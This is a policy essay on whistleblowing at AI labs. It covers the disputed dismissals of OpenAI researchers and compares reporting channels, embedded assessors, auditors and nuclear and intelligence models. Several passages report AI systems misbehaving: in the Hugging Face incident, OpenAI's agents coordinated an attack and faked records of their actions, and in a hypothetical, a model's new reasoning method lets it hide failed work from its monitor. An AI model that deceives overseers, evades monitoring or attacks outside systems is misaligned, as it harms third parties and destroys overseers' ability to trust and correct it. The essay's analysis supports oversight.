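In Korbak's case, proportionality depends on what METR was already entitled to see. Sending an extra detail to researchers who were lawfully reading internal records does little harm if they keep it safe, but a lab can reasonably worry that they won't. On 31 August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believed that the attackers had reached no sensitive information. Sending METR the details of an unreleased model's architecture would still have created a second place from which they could be stolen.

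The fact that a security guard escorted Korbak out proves little about why the lab dismissed him. Once a lab decides to dismiss someone with access to sensitive systems, it has good reason to end that access immediately, whatever its motive.

An honest employer can normally say what the employee did, and its explanation should not change much. OpenAI's public statements have been vague but fairly consistent. It first cited mishandled information and later a "pattern of misconduct", which is broader but does not contradict the first explanation. However, its public account differs from what the researchers say it told them. Korbak and Balesni both say they were dismissed because of their contacts with outside safety organisations, whereas Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR.

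A company may have good reasons to be vague in public. Describing a leaked secret spreads it further, and accusing a former employee of specific misconduct risks a defamation suit. These reasons don't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the employees themselves, who presumably know what they sent. Balesni invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. A letter to each of them naming the documents and the rule would have taken OpenAI very little effort and made the accusation of pretext much harder to sustain.

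The public evidence therefore supports criticism of OpenAI's procedure more than any conclusion about its motive. If the three are telling the truth about their exit conversations, the company gave them almost no chance to answer the charges. That is unfair to them, and it leaves their colleagues guessing what the rule is. But a company can follow an unfair procedure even when its case is sound.

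**Independent review.** An independent reviewer with access to the records could settle most of these uncertainties. Bot Mutiny found no report of such a review by 11 October. The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which oversee safety at the company. But if Balesni is right that board members supported his work, some of the people responsible for oversight may be witnesses in his case.

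Employees can also seek an outside decision by suing, since a judge can order an employer to hand over its emails and investigation file. Devin Kim sued xAI in June 2026. Claims in such a suit are one side's account unless the employer admits them or a court finds them proved. Korbak and Balesni would have a stronger claim if they had also reported a danger to their managers, because the whistleblower laws don't cover reports to a private evaluator.

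A reviewer could make progress on the 2026 cases with only a few documents. The most important are the policies in force when Korbak was writing to METR, his messages, Balesni's documents before and after he removed the sensitive parts, the log of Wang's IT requests, and a list of how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules. OpenAI has nearly all of these and could show them to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement.

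## Which arrangements could protect both secrets and the people who report dangers?

An independent reviewer can treat an employee fairly after a dismissal, but by then the model the employee was worried about may be in use. Employees need a way to report dangers earlier without giving the lab's secrets to a rival or losing their livelihoods. Labs, governments and outside research organisations all offer such channels, which differ in how a report reaches its recipient, who sees the secrets in it, and whether that person can act on it.

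### Reporting inside the lab

Internal reporting protects secrets best because nothing leaves the company. An employee typically fills in a form or calls a hotline, and someone in the legal or compliance department decides whether to investigate. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to let covered employees report anonymously if they believe the lab is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law's transparency rules. The lab must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers at least once a quarter, except any accused in a report.

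This lets the board see complaints directly, but quarterly reporting can be too slow. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents set up their main message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July, according to Greenblatt. A warning sent on 8 July might not have reached the directors until late September. People could also still identify an anonymous reporter from access logs or because only a few people ran the test.

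How well an internal reporting channel works depends largely on who receives the reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic instead let staff anonymously notify the executive in charge of the policy, and promised a route to the board for complaints about that executive. This avoids the legal team's conflict of interest, but the executive still works for the people who want to launch the model.

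The office that receives complaints can also disappear. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, that team was the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart. An employee who knew to report biological risks to that team would have to find out who had taken over its work. A committee of independent directors would be more durable, but it would need its own technical advisers so that it didn't have to rely on management to assess complaints about management.

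### What the labs have published about their channels

Neither employees nor outsiders can judge a reporting channel without knowing its rules. In July 2025 the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative started a campaign to get AI labs to publish the rules for their channels. Five of the six companies it approached had not done so, according to *Call on AI companies*. The Information reported that one company, which the campaigners didn't name, sent them a cease-and-desist letter.

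The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored seven companies. Four scored zero on whether they explicitly protect employees who report that the company has broken its own safety framework. All seven scored zero on training staff and managers to handle reports. Some of these zeros may be due more to secrecy than to bad rules, because graders can't give credit for rules they haven't seen.

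By that autumn, OpenAI had a public policy, dating from October 2024. Anthropic said its policy was not yet public but that it expected to share more soon, and Google cited its public code of conduct and several internal policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic has since taken similar steps, and OpenAI updated its policy after that. The campaign seems to have helped, though SB 53 was also pushing the labs in this direction. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI labs’ internal channels* compares seven labs and still finds wide differences in what employees may report, how the lab protects them, and how independent the review is.

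Because a published policy doesn't show whether the channel works, the campaign also asks labs to publish how their reporting systems perform and what comes of the reports. These figures would need careful reading, because a lab with three complaints a year may be well run or may have frightened its staff. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at listed American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Companies that welcome complaints may also be better managed in other ways, but the finding is a good reason not to treat few reports as a sign of safety.

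Even a good internal channel is of little use if senior managers already know about the danger and want to launch anyway.

### Reporting to an official

The European Commission opened a reporting tool for its AI Office in November 2025. Anyone with a professional link to a model developer can send an encrypted report in any official EU language. The reporter can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions, which matters because investigators often have to drop an anonymous tip when they can't ask what it means. The reports go to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and whose officials are legally required to protect trade secrets.

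Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. An employee therefore doesn't have to copy or send the evidence herself. She can write, "Ask for the results of the March test of the monitoring system," and the office can demand them from the lab. This protects both her and the lab, because she has taken nothing.

American trade secret immunity covers confidential reports to federal, state and local officials, so an engineer in San Francisco who sent a training method to regulators in Brussels probably couldn't rely on it. Sending a pointer to the evidence instead is particularly useful in that situation.

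California's main reporting tool is designed for companies. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public, including employees, can also report incidents to the office. But SB 53's protections for covered employees list the attorney general and federal authorities as outside recipients, not the Office of Emergency Services. An employee who uses the state's incident form may therefore have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general.

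Most kinds of critical safety incident also count only if someone has already been hurt. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must clearly raise catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because the agents faked some records of their actions during a test of hacking, not of deception. But a company's lawyers could dispute nearly every term in that definition. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, complained in September that OpenAI's reply to his questions named no law enforcement or government agency that the company had told about the attack.

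OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both the Californian and European laws. The framework covers models that the company has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally, so an employee worried about an unreleased model may find it harder to show which published commitment the company has broken.

The European channel looks better for complicated technical warnings because the recipient has specialist staff and can demand the documents. But it covers only breaches of the Act, and it can't protect the jobs of the people who build most frontier models.

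### METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI

A lab can let outside assessors in to investigate and publish what they learn, with the secrets removed, instead of relying on an employee to carry information out. Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack with two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits in July and August 2026.

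They read, largely with the help of AI agents, about 1,300 records of what OpenAI's agents had done and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. This was far more than a government official had seen at the time. But they could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. They also could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

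If the investigators had visited only once, their report would have been based mostly on evidence that OpenAI had chosen. On the first two visits, the company supplied about 285 records that it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out what this selection might miss, and on the third visit they received a much fuller set.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed the researchers to quote 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the others. The researchers could say publicly whether the cuts mattered, and they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This arrangement protects secrets fairly well and still lets readers learn, from people who saw the removed material, whether it affects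 the conclusions.

The limits on scope were more serious. OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to fix the problem. They also did not examine the agents' use of message boards during training in May, or the later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

Members of Congress focused on these gaps. Casar called the researchers "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access. Blumenthal (2026), a senator from Connecticut, asked whether OpenAI had refused the researchers any information, when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He cited a newspaper report that the audit covered data from a single week. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the records the investigators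 read came from its last week, so the criticism was fair in substance.

In an earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026), 29 House members asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company that such an incident might happen. The investigators' seven questions did not include this one, which employees are best placed to answer. Outside assessors can reconstruct what a model did from its records, but they will learn much less about who objected and what managers replied unless staff can talk to them freely.

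METR and Redwood took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis, but they still depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators again and that this concern affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. If the law required labs to admit assessors, those assessors would have less reason to worry about this.

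### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Visits after an incident can't prevent it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident either, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo wants outsiders to work inside labs with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to set up such a programme, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

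On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four embedded assessors. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff may study several models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment and must approve the people Transluce sends.

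Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo's arrangement is longer, with six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that limits on its access may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

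For an employee who wants to report a danger, the rules on conversations matter most. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

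OpenAI has a legitimate reason for this rule. It stops an outsider from collecting secrets piece by piece in the canteen, and makes clear to employees whom they may talk to, which the company's dismissed researchers had asked for. But a cautious employee will not approach an assessor who must then tell management, especially after OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact. OpenAI could let anyone speak privately to an assessor about a danger, as long as they talk on site and no documents leave. The assessor would investigate without naming the source. This would add little security risk, since OpenAI has already vetted the assessor, who has promised confidentiality.

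Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models, which are often the strongest. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee does nothing, the public may never learn there was a problem. Sending the same unredacted report to a government body would close this gap without publishing a secret.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The next group of outsiders will be external auditors. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. President Trump's AI task force has since met the companies and set a deadline for external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire the auditors by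 31 December, and standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards are to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

This order is a little odd, because the companies will choose their auditors before they have settled the standards to audit against. Companies hiring their own auditors is also a familiar problem, because an auditor can lose a lot of money by being strict with a client. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting.

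Financial auditing has at least one rule worth copying. Since 1995, auditors of listed American companies who find a serious illegal act have had to report it to the board if management won't fix it. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by the end of the next day. For AI, the rule would have to cover serious dangers as well as illegal acts. An employee could then tell an auditor about a danger and know that the information would reach an official unless somebody dealt with it.

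OpenAI has also backed two Californian bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors, according to its *AI policy window*. Clear standards would help show whether an auditor had enough access. In some earlier work, OpenAI asked outsiders only to check its methods and evidence, because they lacked the infrastructure to run the tests themselves (OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*). That is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it can't reveal a result that the company left out, which an employee could report privately.

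### How nuclear plants handle warnings

American nuclear plants combine strict security with a right to report dangers. Since 1978, what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act has protected their employees and contractors from retaliation for raising safety concerns. A worker who thinks a cooling pump is faulty can report it to a supervisor, the plant's concerns programme or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant.

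The NRC makes reporting easy by keeping inspectors at each plant. A worker can speak to one of them during a shift or call a hotline. A panel of NRC staff then decides, usually within a month, whether to inspect the equipment, open an investigation or ask the company to look into the concern without revealing the source. The NRC later writes to the worker with its findings. For much of the 2010s, it received several hundred allegations a year.

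Nuclear plants also have secrets that could help an attacker, such as the positions of guards and weaknesses in alarms. The rules restrict these details to people who need them and have passed checks, including NRC inspectors. A guard who notices a gap in the defences can therefore explain it fully to an inspector who understands it, without making it public. Plant owners may not use employment contracts or settlements to discourage workers from contacting the NRC.

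The NRC can also fine a plant for retaliation. This is separate from the claim for reinstatement and pay that a dismissed worker takes to the Department of Labor. The fine is valuable because most employees deciding whether to speak can't expect much from the department's procedure. Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that only 3.6% of employees who brought Sarbanes-Oxley complaints to the department in the law's first three years won at the initial stage, though that was a different statute and some of the complaints were surely weak.

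The nuclear system has failed badly too. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, objected that the company's Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut was moving all its hot fuel into a storage pool at once during refuelling, contrary to its licence. He got little response from the company and went to the NRC, where staff had known about the practice for years. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were shut.

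The NRC's response is the part of this case most useful to AI labs. Before any reactor could restart, the company had to pay for independent overseers to examine how it treated employees who raised concerns. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but Millstone 1 never did. The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million in 1997, the largest penalty it had imposed at the time, but losing permission to operate was a far stronger incentive.

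No American regulator has this power over AI labs. A lab could still copy the easier parts, such as an on-site assessor whom anyone may approach and a written answer to every report, both guaranteed by contract. But without a regulator that can stop the work, the lab's managers would decide how much effect these measures have. Employees also need a second place to report dangers because, as Millstone showed, regulators can grow too used to the companies they supervise.

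### How intelligence agencies handle warnings

Intelligence officers may never publish the secrets they work with, so they send complaints to people who are cleared to read them. Under a 1998 law, an officer with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, an official inside the agency who investigates misconduct. The inspector has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress's intelligence committees. If the inspector doesn't find it credible, the officer can still go to the committees after following instructions on how to contact them securely.

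The deadlines are a good idea because delay is the easiest way to suppress a complaint, but they only work if officials obey them. In August 2019 an officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The Justice Department advised the acting head of national intelligence that the law did not require him to forward it, and he missed the seven-day limit. Congress received the complaint in late September, after Atkinson told the committees it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

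The system partly worked, because the complaint reached Congress without its author's name on it. It got there because an inspector told the committees that his superior was holding something back, and he lost his job for doing so. A lab's internal investigator would need similar courage if the chief executive had the power to dismiss them.

Protection for ordinary complainants has been much weaker. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an official review of 190 cases of alleged retaliation at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had sided with the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints must have lacked merit, but it is hard to believe that nearly all did, and agencies that investigate themselves in secret have little reason to rule against themselves.

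The intelligence model therefore protects secrets better than it protects the people who report dangers. An AI lab that adopted only its secrecy would restrict whom employees may tell, while giving them little assurance that they can safely report to the people they are allowed to tell.

### What brings out useful reports

Financial rewards may encourage employees to report fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and a law dating from the Civil War gives people who reveal fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Other differences between healthcare and other industries may also contribute to the gap. Of the employees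 in the study who gave their names, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used cases under the same law to test whether rewards simply attract bad complaints. They found that stronger financial incentives led to more suits, and that the government investigated for longer, joined a larger share of the suits and settled more of them. It would be unlikely to do this if the extra complaints were mostly worthless. Noise is still a problem, since the SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and more than 14,000 came from two people.

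Reducing the harm from retaliation also encourages people to report dangers. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints when their states raised unemployment benefits, particularly where the risk of retaliation was greater. The higher benefits gave workers more to live on if they were dismissed, but didn't reward them for complaining.

This second approach seems better suited to AI labs. The SEC's awards of 10–30% can be worth millions because its penalties are large. The same percentage of California's maximum $1 million fine for breaking SB 53's transparency rules would be $100,000–300,000, or roughly two to six months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Few people would risk a career and unvested shares for that. A reward that depends on a penalty would also pay nothing to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

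A lab could instead promise that if it dismisses anyone within a year of their safety report, it will keep paying them and let their shares vest until an independent reviewer has decided the case. Ten such disputes a year, each lasting a full year, would cost about $5.6 million in pay at the median rate. A lab worth hundreds of billions can easily afford this. Some poor performers would file a report to get a year's pay, so the reviewer would need the power to stop payments quickly when a complaint was plainly invented. An employee on a work visa would also need a guarantee of continued sponsorship.

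Rewards may still be worth offering for clear violations, such as hiding a required test result from investors. To discourage people from bypassing their employer, the SEC treats an employee who reports internally first, and then to the agency within 120 days, as having reported to the agency on the earlier date. This gives the lab a chance to fix the problem without the employee losing priority to someone who reports to the SEC in the meantime.

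### Who should be allowed to receive what

None of these channels works for every kind of information. The risk of a leak depends on how many people receive a secret as well as who they are. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With five recipients, the chance of a leak is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). With a hundred, it is about 63%. Secrets that would help a rival or an attacker should therefore go to very few people, while other information can be shared much more widely.

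| Kind of information | Independent directors | A designated official | An outside assessor | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No copy; can order tests | No copy; can order tests on the lab's machines | Supervised use on the lab's machines | No |
| Algorithmic secrets | Yes | As much as the danger requires, preferably read on site | As much as the test requires | The danger, but not the method |
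| Safety information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except instructions for misuse |
| Conduct of management | Yes, except to a director whom the report accuses | Yes | Yes, if it affects the assessment | Yes, except legal advice and colleagues' private lives |

The table describes a reasonable set of rules, not current American law. It assumes that the official has technical staff, secure storage and the power to demand documents, and that an employee may go to any recipient in her row without telling her manager first.

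The row for algorithmic secrets is the difficult one. Suppose a lab invents a training method that makes a model cheaper to run by letting it do most of its reasoning in numbers instead of words. The lab's monitoring system reads words, and an engineer finds that the model now hides failed work from it. She can't explain why without describing the method, which is worth a great deal to rivals. The example is plausible. Blumenthal asked OpenAI what it had done to assess whether two technical changes in its Astra model, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight.

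She should start with what she can report without revealing the training method. In test runs with planted failures, the monitor caught 180 of 200 when the lab trained the model the old way and 40 of 200 when it used the new method. Those figures show the danger without giving a competitor anything to build from.

She sends them to the independent directors, with the name and date of the document that describes the method. The directors are allowed to read that document, and they ask an assessor to repeat the test on the lab's machines. If they don't act within, say, 14 days, she sends the same page to the official. The page only points to the document, so she hasn't revealed the method or copied a file. The official demands the document from the lab and reads it on site with an expert. If the result holds up, the lab or the official can publish the two detection rates and what the lab will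 do about them.

The lab may reply that the planted failures were unrealistic. That could be true, and the official can't settle it from the two percentages alone. Someone outside the company then has to understand the method, so perhaps three more people learn the secret. If each of them has a 1% chance of leaking it, the added risk is about 3%. That risk seems worth taking when a model hides its failures and is about to run on millions of computers. The directors and the assessor would probably be enough for a small fault in a model still in the laboratory.

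A rival that reads about the fall in detection will still guess that the lab has changed how its model reasons, and just knowing that a method works can save a competitor months. The lab could delay publishing the figures while it fixes the monitor, but the delay needs a fixed limit, or it will last as long as the method is profitable.

The plan doesn't yet work in the United States, because an engineer there has to choose between the body that can protect her and the one that can best understand her report. California's attorney general can protect a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk, but has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The European AI Office has the experts, and it can demand the document if the lab offers the model in Europe and may have broken the AI Act, but it can't protect an engineer in San Francisco.
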